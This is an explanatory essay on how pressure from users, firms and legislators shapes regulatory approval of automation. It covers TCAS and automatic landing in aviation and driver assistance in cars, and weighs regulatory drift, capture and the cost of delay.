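# How demand pressure has shaped the approval of new automation in safety-critical industries

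## How new automation gets approved and where demand enters

Automated equipment in aircraft and cars can kill people when it fails, so governments control how it comes into use. An aviation authority examines a new aircraft design before passengers fly on it. European authorities also approve each type of car before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own. Demand pressure is any push from users, sellers, politicians or the public to have a system approved, or required, sooner or on easier terms. It has accompanied many of the large steps in automation, from airliners that land themselves in fog to cars that steer while the driver watches, and governments now face it over the release of advanced AI. People disagree about whether it has weakened safety standards or mostly brought useful equipment into service earlier. The answer depends a good deal on which part of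 the approval process the pressure affected.

### The steps in aviation

Approval in aviation consists of several decisions, made at different times and sometimes by different people. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a cockpit device that queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft, is a convenient example. The airline version, TCAS II, also issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described the approval steps in *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989) as airlines prepared to install the device.

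Approval begins with a performance standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a Technical Standard Order that sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment and leaves the design to the manufacturer. For TCAS II, the FAA required a bearing accuracy of at least 15 degrees, and some manufacturers were offering about 3 degrees. Most of the technical content came from RTCA, a joint government and industry committee. It consisted largely of computer algorithms, which the committee revised several times after 1983. Industry therefore helps write the standard before any lobbying takes place.

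A manufacturer whose equipment meets the order receives an authorization for the equipment alone. The aircraft needs its own approval. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides that process into seven phases, and the second sets the certification basis, the rules the design must meet. If a design has novel features, the FAA can add special conditions, which are rules written for that design alone. It can also grant exemptions or accept other measures that give equivalent safety. The applicant then proposes how it will demonstrate compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA evaluates the plan. Ground and flight tests follow. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate, its finding that the design complies. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build copies.

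Equipment added after an aircraft has been certificated goes through a different approval process. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* provides for a supplemental type certificate when someone makes a major change to a certificated design. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that an airline that obtained one for fitting TCAS to a Boeing 727-200 could reuse it across its 727-200 fleet if the aircraft were all the same. Usually they differed slightly, and the differences required more engineering work and further FAA approval.

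Permission to operate is separate from approval of the equipment. The FAA certificates airlines, pilots and mechanics as well as aircraft, and a crew may be allowed to rely on new equipment only within limits. When Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype TCAS II on one Boeing 727 in 1987, its pilots could use the information only in visual flight conditions. The units that United and Northwest tried out from 1988 were certified for the full range of airline operations.

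Because approval involves so many steps, "certification" can mean several things. In 1987 Congress required the FAA to complete "certification" of TCAS II by 30 June 1989, without specifying which step it meant. The FAA can approve an equipment standard without certificating anything, and before anyone has tested the standard in flight, so the Office of Technology Assessment judged the requirement open to interpretation. A regulator facing such a deadline has some choice about which step counts as meeting it.

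### Cars

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* defines type approval as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. Each member state has an approval authority, which designates laboratories and inspection bodies, called technical services, to carry out tests. Once the authority has approved the type, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds. Technology that the existing rules do not cover can be approved through an exemption under Article 39.

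The United States does not require government approval before a new vehicle goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes minimum safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, with a legal duty to take "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) lists speed and cost among the reasons for self-certification, which avoids lengthy government-mandated testing and lets manufacturers bring new technology to market quickly. After vehicles go on sale, NHTSA buys more than 100 a year and runs more than 500 crash and crash-avoidance tests on them. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and then offer owners a remedy, usually free. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall.

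NHTSA acknowledges that a vehicle can meet every standard and still have a safety defect. The standards may be an even weaker check on novel designs. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if its design prevents the agency from running the standard tests on it.

The difference between the two systems matters a great deal for driver assistance, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, reports that the EU has specific technical rules for assisted driving systems and the United States has none. A company that wants to sell such a system in Europe must persuade an authority to approve it. In the United States it needs no such approval, so pressure acts instead on whether NHTSA writes a standard and how readily it pursues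 defects.

### Safety targets and the evidence for them

To judge a design, a regulator needs some idea of how safe is safe enough. A target level of safety is a numerical limit on how often a system may fail catastrophically. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces the aviation target to the 1970s, when there were roughly four accidents per million flying hours worldwide. If aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them, that made four per ten million hours, and since the aim was to improve on the record, the objective became fewer than one per ten million. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the next step. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 distinct failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing the allowance among them means each may occur at most once in a billion hours. The tenth and the hundred are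 both round-number assumptions, so the target is best understood as a demanding convention based on one decade's accident record.

It is also far too strict for anyone to verify by flying, as the rule of three shows. If a system has a probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if no failure occurs in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

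If an automatic landing system completes 3,000 landings without a failure, that record supports a failure rate below one in 1,000, but not one much lower. Supporting a rate below one in ten million landings would take 30 million landings without a failure. Supporting a rate below one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, so 3,000 landings in calm air would be weak evidence of how the system handles gusts.

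Manufacturers therefore make up the difference with analysis. They estimate how often individual parts fail and combine the estimates. For example, if two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. If both channels run the same faulty software, their failures are not independent and the calculation does not hold. The FAA's guidance on such analyses, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying assumptions and data sources, and much of the argument for safety depends on them. An outsider can see whether a flight test took place, but it is much harder to see whether a deadline led an examiner to accept an assumption the examiner would otherwise have questioned.

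### Who wants approval, and who wants a requirement

Operators often want a capability they do not yet have, or a more workable version of it. Airlines have to work with the equipment every day, so they tend to ask for changes even when they are enthusiastic about it. United's 1988 trial of TCAS II found the device highly desirable for routine airline use, on condition that its makers changed the logic to prevent disruptive and unnecessary advisories. The trial report also raised concerns about installing it on a whole fleet.

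Firms competing for sales have a more direct interest in when approval comes. Emails that Reuters obtained show Tesla pressing the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, to scale back its review of the company's driver assistance system and objecting to a €365,000 bill (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). Sellers can also recruit their customers, as Tesla did in November 2025 when it urged its drivers to contact RDW and express enthusiasm about the schedule. RDW thanked those who had written, asked people to stop because the messages were taking up customer-service time, and said they would not affect whether the schedule held.

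Accidents create a different kind of demand. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, the airline industry began its first concerted effort to develop an airborne collision avoidance system. Since the 2025 midair collision in Washington, congressional leaders have been working on a requirement for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that House and Senate lawmakers reached an agreement in November 2026, with the provisions on military aviation still under negotiation.

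Governments may also want an industry to succeed. The US Senate's Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act concerns the certification of new kinds of aircraft, including electric air taxis that take off vertically. Senator Ted Budd, who supports the bill, spoke of the need to "quickly incorporate innovative technology" into US airspace. These sources of demand overlap, because legislators may speak for grieving families in one bill and for manufacturers in the next.

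Some of this demand is for approval and some is for a mandate. A company seeking approval wants permission to sell or use something. If the regulator refuses or delays, the company loses money and everyone else carries on as before. A mandate requires operators to fit the equipment, and those who would rather not pay for it may well lobby for more time. It also creates demand for approval, because airlines cannot lawfully fit a device by the deadline unless the regulator has approved it. The 1987 law on TCAS did both. It gave the FAA until June 1989 to finish certification and required the equipment on every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991.

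### What pressure can change

Demand can most visibly affect timing, and legislators can act on timing with more or less force. The TCAS deadline was a statutory duty, while the Senate bill takes a milder approach. It would give the FAA 270 days to publish expected time ranges for the main steps of certification. According to *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines* (Ryan, 2026), the ranges would be nonbinding, the FAA could exclude complex matters, and an applicant could not go to court over a missed date.

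Pressure may instead change the standard, so that a system can be approved on less evidence or an operator can install less equipment. It may also change the scope of permitted use. Under a pilot program that began with a US executive order in June 2025, electric and hybrid-electric aircraft have flown real missions before receiving type certification, including a relay flight that carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that the FAA will use what the participants learn to write its rules, so a change in scope now may affect the standard later. Scope can also be geographical. If a majority of member states vote for a European exemption, it covers the whole EU, but if the vote fails, it remains valid only in the country that granted it. The vote on Tesla's system may take place on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A*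 (2026).

Finally, demand can change who checks compliance. Regulators delegate some findings of compliance to the manufacturer's own staff, and the Senate bill would require new guidance on which findings the FAA may delegate and which it should keep. That guidance could expand or reduce delegation. The committee also added a requirement to consult the FAA's inspectors and engineers and the main pilots' organization, all of whom have reasons to resist careless delegation.

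### Showing that pressure made the difference

The best evidence that pressure changed an approval, rather than just coinciding with it, is a document in which the regulator gives its reason, as the FAA did in its TCAS rule. The FAA received 70 comments on its proposal, about half of which raised concerns about the schedule. It left the main dates alone because it was bound by the 1987 law. But in response to the comments, it let aircraft with 20 to 30 seats carry the simpler TCAS I, which shows nearby traffic without telling the pilot how to avoid it, and extended the time for fitting TCAS I from five years to six.

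It is much less clear whether Congress brought the main deadline forward. Four months before the law passed, the FAA had proposed its own three-year deadline for large aircraft. If those three years ran from the final rule, then expected in late 1988, the equipment would have been due in late 1991 anyway. In that case, the law's main effect was to stop the FAA from extending the deadline.

Regulators seldom record that they yielded to pressure, so a rule change that follows lobbying also counts as evidence, though weaker, since the lobbyists may have been right on the merits. The Tesla emails are weaker still, because they show that the company applied pressure but not whether RDW reduced its review. RDW's statement that messages from drivers would change nothing does not settle this, because a regulator would probably say so either way.

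Where documents are missing, it can help to compare a regulator with one under less pressure, provided that both make the same kind of decision, as when two aviation authorities examine the same aircraft. Comparing Europe with the United States on driver assistance is not fair, since a system may reach American roads first simply because no authority there has to approve it.

A short timetable alone is weak evidence that demand rushed an approval. The timetable for certifying TCAS II was only eighteen months, but the FAA had chosen the system in 1981 and developers had demonstrated its forerunner in 1974. Heavy pressure does not reliably produce a short timetable either. Air taxi companies have had the support of a presidential order and a sympathetic Congress, yet their planned launch has slipped from 2023 to 2024, then to 2025 and 2026. AIN reported that the FAA had certified none of their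 aircraft by December 2026.

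## Three views of what demand does to approval

People who agree on the chronology of an approval can still disagree about how demand pressure affected it. Some may conclude that examiners gave way, others that a useful device reached passengers years late, and others that lobbying and deadlines mattered little compared with how the industry works. All three views have a serious literature behind them, although much of it concerns ships, medicines and nuclear reactors rather than automation.

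### Pressure weakens approval

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how an organization can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should. He pictured work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, a workload that staff will not accept, and accidents. Managers avoid bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both responses move work toward the accident boundary. Because people constantly try small variations in how they work, activity drifts in that direction over time. Safety campaigns push it back, but only while they last.

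The drift is hard to notice because hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection. A person who skips one check sees no bad result because the other layers still hold, and does not know that a colleague elsewhere has relaxed one of them. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns had each made savings that were sensible locally, but none of them could see the combined effect.

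Rasmussen extended the account to the people who approve ships. He argued that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s neutralized the insurers and national authorities that should have restrained shipowners. Owners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that set technical rules for ships and inspect them, and the owners and societies together did not keep legislators properly informed.

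An aviation authority faces pressure from its workload and from legislators who ask about approval dates, even though it cannot go bankrupt. If Rasmussen's argument applies here, an examiner short of time might accept a weakly supported assumption about how often a part fails. The aircraft then flies safely because its other protections work, and the next examiner finds the assumption already established. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of change the normalization of deviance. Her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger describes how engineers found damage to rubber seals that the design did not allow for. With each safe return they came to accept more damage, without thinking they were breaking rules.

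Drift explains accidents much more easily than it predicts them. After a disaster, an investigator can nearly always find decisions that saved money, but similar decisions are common in organizations that haven't had one. Rasmussen also attributed too much to markets. He listed Chernobyl among the accidents that grew out of "an aggressive, competitive environment", although the plant belonged to a Soviet state industry.

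Some organizations also seem to resist the drift. A World Bank workshop in October 1989 discussed "high reliability organizations" that operate efficiently and safely close to the boundary, and noted that the regulation of many complex industries had fallen behind the technology. Such organizations keep looking for early signs of trouble, invite doubt and do not assume that good results guarantee future safety, according to *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*. Rasmussen thought that working near a clearly marked boundary could be safer than demanding a wide margin that people would gradually use up. Drift is therefore best treated as a tendency that other forces can offset, and anyone who says it happened in a particular approval needs to show which check weakened.

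Capture theory traces the weakness to the regulator's interests rather than its habits. Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein developed the idea in the 1950s, and the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman made it more precise in the 1970s. Large firms gain more from political action than small ones and can organize it more easily, so they are better able to shape a law or how an agency applies it. Stigler advised scholars to ignore a regulation's announced purpose and infer the real one from who benefits.

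Capture can also lead to strict standards. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave the example of the US limit on workplace cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, because the expense kept newcomers out. A captured aviation authority might likewise be lenient with an established manufacturer and very strict with a start-up.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model of drug approval to identify a serious flaw in Stigler's rule of inference. An agency learns something about a company from each application the company submits, so it is less uncertain about familiar companies and can decide on their applications sooner, even if their safety records are somewhat worse than average. Large firms submit more applications, so they get faster approvals even if the agency has no wish to favor them. A 1995 study by the US General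 Accounting Office found shorter reviews for firms that submitted more drugs, but either capture or learning could produce that pattern. Quick treatment of Boeing or Airbus could also result from either, and some record of the regulator's reasons would be needed to tell which.

### Slow approval costs lives

A regulator can approve a product that turns out to be dangerous, or it can delay one that would have saved lives. The public reacts very differently to the two errors because a crash has a date and identifiable victims, while people who die because a device was delayed usually never know that it might have saved them. Agencies have reason to care about these reactions. Carpenter notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and that observers credit the refusal with helping the agency win wider powers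 in 1962. It is hard to think of an agency that earned comparable credit by approving something early. Critics of slow approval conclude that regulators left to themselves will be too cautious, and that demand from users helps correct this.

Peltzman made the classic case against stricter drug approval in 1973. The 1962 law required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. He concluded that far fewer new drugs reached the market afterward, and that patients lost more from this than they gained from being spared ineffective drugs. Carpenter accepts part of this, citing Peltzman and others for the finding that stricter approval leads firms to develop fewer drugs and to develop them more slowly. But the size of the loss depends on how many of the missing drugs would have worked, which nobody can observe directly.

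The argument also applies much better to products that may save lives, such as collision warning devices, than to equipment that saves fuel or salaries, where a year's delay mainly costs money.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, applied the argument to self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions they explored. The totals were comparable in the best case for waiting, but in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

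RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of 500 modeled futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulations delay sales until 2040, when the cars are almost perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

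Very little of that difference comes from the cars being 10% safer at the start. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Cars that were 10% safer and covered 5% of all miles would prevent about 185 deaths a year (0.10 × 0.05 × 37,000), while cars that were 90% safer and covered half of all miles would prevent nearly 17,000. The gains in the report come late, with thousands of deaths prevented over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The case for early release therefore depends on how much it speeds up later improvement and adoption.

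Kalra and Groves argue that widespread use speeds up improvement a good deal, because the software learns from the miles it drives. Waiting does about as well only if the cars can improve rapidly without widespread use, which they consider implausible. This is an assumption about engineering that their model cannot test. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents the calculation, which works out deaths from the user's own hypotheses about adoption and improvement and does not forecast either one. The 2020 start date was also hypothetical, and the year passed without any such car on sale.

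A harder problem is knowing that the car is 10% safer before allowing it on sale. Kalra and Paddock found in *Driving to Safety* that developers would have to drive their cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), automated cars would have to drive 482 million kilometers without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that they are safer than human drivers.

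Showing a margin of only 10% takes much more driving, because the two rates are so close. The figure of 482 million kilometers implies that human drivers have about one fatal crash per 105 million kilometers. Suppose they would have N fatal crashes over some distance, so that a car 10% safer would have about 0.9N. Chance alone makes the car's total vary by roughly the square root of 0.9N, and for 95% confidence the gap of 0.1N has to be about 1.645 times that. N must therefore be about 244 crashes, which would take human drivers some 25 billion kilometers. Even over that distance, a car that really was 10% safer would pass the test only about half the time. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) treats how to decide beforehand whether a car will be safer than a human as the real question about release, since agreeing that it should be safer does not answer that.

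Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks average safety is the wrong test. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that all cars become autonomous and US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, and thinks it would be right not to. The example is deliberately extreme, but automation could also make passengers safer and pedestrians less safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists such transfers of risk, along with negligence and equity, among the reasons why a lower net risk than human drivers is not enough.

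Koopman also has practical objections. A software update can make a car's past safety record a poor predictor of its future safety, and cheap automated travel may put more cars on the road, so that deaths rise even as each mile becomes safer. He reports that no company yet has enough data to draw a statistically credible conclusion about deaths.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Koopman wants a car to meet several minimum requirements, including being at least as safe as human drivers, but he does not ask for perfection and sees no reason to hold a car back once it meets them all. Kalra said that a backlash against a crash could halt the industry and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and said that this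 had not influenced the peer-reviewed report.

### The industry's structure decides

Aviation is a good place to see whether competition reliably wears down safety, since airlines have thin margins and manufacturers compete fiercely for orders. Will Hunt examined this in a 2020 report for the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, drawing on interviews with people in the industry. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety as aviation adopts AI. He saw a gentle "race to the top", in which firms favor stricter rules instead of seeking out the most lenient ones, as they do in a race to the bottom.

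Part of the explanation is that airlines and manufacturers share a reputation. A crash makes travelers nervous about flying in general, so firms discourage one another from competing on safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. A manufacturer whose aircraft crash also faces fines and lost orders. Firms had therefore started by using AI for less critical work, such as planning routes and predicting when parts need maintenance.

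Hunt also found that companies may want more regulation so that they can move faster. Writing in Fortune (2020), he described Andy Taylor of NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, who hoped to use AI at Heathrow to detect when an aircraft had cleared the runway. The biggest obstacle was the lack of safety rules for such a system, which meant Taylor would have to build the safety case from scratch. Manufacturers hesitated because they expected rules to come and did not want to invest heavily in a product that might not comply. Companies in this position want the regulator to write a standard rather than relax one.

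Hunt's evidence has limits. People who work in aviation have an interest in describing the industry as careful. Since nobody could yet certify AI for the most critical functions, there was also not much of a race to observe. Boeing had strong reputational reasons to be careful while it developed the 737 MAX, and the penalties Gupta mentions came after two of the aircraft had crashed.

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, explains aviation's record differently. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts from the fact that testing alone cannot demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Downer argues that even the component tests behind manufacturers' calculations are open to doubt, because nobody can be sure that a test resembles real use in every way that matters. To certify a jet engine, for example, technicians fire freshly killed birds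 into it from a cannon, and experts still argue about the species, number and speed of the birds. Such doubts are harmless for most products, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours leaves almost no room for error.

Yet when airlines have flown a new type for long enough to check, the predictions have usually proved right. Downer argues that this is because regulators really depend on the record of earlier aircraft, not on the tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old. This works because manufacturers change so little between designs, a habit he calls design stability. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades before putting either into airliners, although both promised large savings in weight and fuel. They also study failures closely.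 After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators traced the cause to stresses at the corners of the rectangular windows, which pressurization tests had missed, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

If Downer is right, the risk from demand pressure depends on how far the new design departs from earlier ones. A regulator can approve a modest variation on a familiar aircraft quickly and still be right. A radically new design is risky however long regulators examine it, because the relevant experience does not exist. His main example is Concorde, which had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash. Downer considers this far worse than the record of conventional jetliners. He thinks regulators should have refused to approve Concorde, and probably would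 have if Britain and France had not invested so much political capital in it.

One crash is weak evidence for that verdict, since at 95% confidence, one crash in 50,000 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. Design stability is also partly a matter of interpretation. Downer acknowledges that many aviation engineers described the move to composites as a radical innovation when Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi studied it. He replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is, but this reply makes his thesis difficult to disprove. Downer and Hunt also disagree about the armed forces. Hunt found that military avionics adopted automation even more slowly than civil aviation did, while Downer describes military designers as the radicals whose risk-taking gives civil aviation an unofficial test program. Both could be right, since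 Hunt was writing about recent automation and Downer about aircraft design in general.

Downer thinks that a safe structure has to be maintained. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had failed to fit its bolts. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer took this as a sign that the company's culture had weakened. He pointed out that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can never perfectly define a light modification, so a manufacturer in a hurry has a strong incentive to describe its design as one. In his account, as in Rasmussen's, commercial pressure can wear away the habits that had made it harmless.

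### A threshold for approval

A little arithmetic clarifies some of the disagreement. Suppose a product brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is unsafe, and the regulator estimates a probability p that it is unsafe. On average, approving it brings (1 − p)B − pL, and refusing it brings nothing. The regulator should therefore approve when p is below B/(B + L). If B is 1 and L is 99, the limit is 1%.

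Now suppose that legislators and customers make trouble for the regulator whenever it refuses approval, and that D measures how bad this trouble is for the regulator. The regulator will then approve when p is below (B + D)/(B + L). If D is 1, the limit rises to 2/100, or 2%. Without any political trouble, doubling the product's usefulness, so that B is 2, would raise the limit almost as much, to 2/101, or 1.98%.

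A regulator with a 1% limit would refuse a product with a 1.5% chance of being unsafe, but either of these regulators would approve it. If B is still 1, approval leaves the public worse off by 0.5 on average (0.985 − 1.485). If B has really doubled, the public gains about 0.49 on average (1.97 − 1.485). An outsider would see the same campaign and the same lower bar in both cases, so they could not conclude from the lower bar alone that the regulator decided badly.

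Critics of slow approval can use the same formula. Suppose the regulator fears blame for a disaster so much that it counts L as 198 when the true loss is 99. Its limit falls to 1/199, about 0.5%, and it refuses some products that the public would be better off having. Political pressure of D = 1 offsets this bias by raising the limit to 2/199, almost exactly the 1% that the regulator should have used.

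Rasmussen and Vaughan describe a problem that the limit does not capture. A hurried examiner may keep to the 1% limit but misjudge p, recording 0.9% for a product whose real chance of being unsafe is 3%. The written standard has not changed, and only someone who reworks the analysis will discover the mistake.

The formula also treats approval as a single decision, whereas a real regulator can wait and learn more, as the agency does in Carpenter's model. The agency watches a series of trials in which harm accumulates at a steady underlying rate plus random variation, and it updates its estimate of the danger as it goes. Its uncertainty after time t is 1/(1/s + t/σ²), where s is the initial uncertainty and σ² measures how noisy the trials are. If both equal 1, uncertainty falls from 1 to 1/2 in the first period but only from 1/10 to 1/11 in the tenth, so waiting is very valuable at first and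 becomes less so over time.

The agency approves once its estimate of the danger falls to a barrier. The barrier is strict at first, because more evidence would still be valuable, and relaxes to δA as the uncertainty shrinks. Here A is the agency's payoff from approving and δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Carpenter proves that a larger A shortens the expected wait among products that are eventually approved. A regulator under pressure therefore tends to approve sooner, on less evidence, and to tolerate more danger.

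In drug approval, A depends on how many people have the disease, how many existing drugs treat it and how many citizens per patient are prepared to lobby. Because A combines medical need with political strength, we can't tell which of the two led to a faster approval after a campaign.

Carpenter assumes that an agency cannot repair its reputation by recalling a bad product, which makes approval effectively irreversible. This assumption fits a medicine or an airliner better than a car whose maker can correct a fault by software update. If mistakes are easy to reverse, the agency loses less by approving early. But a fault may do some harm before anyone finds it, and Koopman warns that an update can introduce a new fault.

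### Where the views part

The historical cases can test what each view predicts. If pressure erodes approval, regulators under pressure should have accepted weaker evidence or a higher failure rate than before. Critics of slow approval could accept that but argue that the old standard was too strict, so the later safety record also matters. Downer would expect pressure to do little harm to a familiar design and much more to an unfamiliar one.

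The three views also differ on deadlines. A deadline that only shortens an application's wait in a queue does not reduce safety, but one that ends a test program early leaves the regulator with less evidence, as in Carpenter's model. Researchers have looked for this effect in drug review. Downer's argument suggests that in aviation, losing a period of limited service would be more serious than losing test time, because the faults that tests miss tend to appear in service.

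They also disagree about whether a regulator can judge something new. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, warn that novelty may hide "unknown unknowns", but they also examine how experienced analysts can help make new technology safe. Downer (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Rational Accidents* that the practices behind aviation's success transfer to other technologies much less easily than people believe. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, have similar doubts about licensing advanced AI as governments license drugs. Kalra and Groves would accept some ignorance at the start because they expect wide use to reduce it.

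Those who fear regulatory capture care most about who does the checking, since a manufacturer's employees share its interest in delivering on time. But those employees usually know the design best, and Downer doubts that outsiders can enforce the judgments that reliability depends on. If he is right, moving the checks from the company to the government would help less than advocates of the change hope.

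Rasmussen's account gives a reason for caution about releasing imperfect automation early, even with a human supervisor who can step in when it fails. The supervisor is one more layer of protection, and people tend to relax the other layers when they believe the supervisor will catch failures. Supervised use also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a good record shows that the person and the machine are safe together but is little evidence that the machine is safe alone.

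Finally, the views differ on whether a regulator under pressure can still refuse. In the threshold model, it approves everything once the loss from refusing is as large as the loss from a disaster, which is 99 in the example. Few regulators face anything like that, and many have a quieter way to refuse. Carpenter notes that the FDA never formally rejected a drug. It called the application "not approvable" and left the company free to return with more data, so some drugs never reached the market. An authority can keep a small company waiting this way for years, but it would have been much harder to do that to Concorde, because two governments were waiting for the answer.

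## Whether demand for landing in fog lowered the standard for automatic landing

Automatic landing is a good first test of these views because airlines badly wanted it and the British regulator set a numerical limit on the acceptable risk before letting them rely on it. If demand lowered the standard, we would expect the regulator to have either raised the permitted accident rate or accepted weaker evidence that the equipment met it.

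### Fog, bombers and the Trident

During the Second World War, bombers sometimes returned to Britain to find fog over every airfield where they could land. The government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946 to solve the problem for military and civil aircraft. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, explained why the unit chose automation. A skillful pilot could follow the best radio beam of the time down to 200 to 250 feet, about 1,200 yards from touchdown, but then had to see the ground to land. A picture of the runway on a cockpit screen would have helped, but radio waves short enough to give a sharp image might not penetrate all weather. Taylor therefore proposed feeding the radio signals to an autopilot, although he thought it was not yet clear whether a "black box" could replace a pilot.

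The work had low priority until 1954, when the Royal Air Force asked for automatic landing on its V-bombers, which carried Britain's nuclear weapons and had to operate in any weather. The aviation minister, Julian Amery, told Parliament that BLEU's system had made over 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962). He was already discussing a civil version with the makers of two new airliners, the Trident and the VC10.

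Amery gave only the number of safe landings, not the number of attempts. Even if none of 10,000 landings had failed, the rule of three would support only a failure rate below about one in 3,300. The military system also had a single channel (one chain of sensors, computers and controls), so one fault could spoil a landing. According to Ferrier's *Blind Faith* (2024), a single channel was acceptable for military aircraft but not for civil ones. Civil approval therefore began with a stricter requirement than the air force's.

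British European Airways (BEA) had the strongest commercial reason to meet the standard for automatic landing. Fog affected its routes more often than any other airline's, and could effectively close Heathrow, its home base, for days at a time. BEA asked for a Trident that could land in zero visibility, and *Automatic Landing* (1964) describes the aircraft as designed from the outset to land fully automatically eventually. The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), which ordered the VC10, flew mainly to places where fog was rarely a problem. Both airlines needed approval from the same authorities at about the same time, so comparing them helps to show what effect demand had.

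In *Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's*, a 1967 report for NASA, Osder called economics both the main reason for landing in all weather and the main constraint on it. Every diverted flight cost money, but so did the equipment, and airlines also needed airports to improve their runways and radio beams.

### How an aircraft lands itself

The aircraft first follows the two radio beams of the instrument landing system. The localizer marks the runway centerline, and the glide slope marks a descent path of about three degrees. Nearby buildings reflect the beams and make them less accurate close to the ground. BLEU therefore had the autopilot stop following the glide slope at about 200 feet and hold the aircraft's attitude and airspeed steady. To keep the aircraft on the centerline, BLEU at first laid mile-long cables on both sides of the runway and had the aircraft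 sense their magnetic field. Better localizer antennas made the cables unnecessary in the early 1960s.

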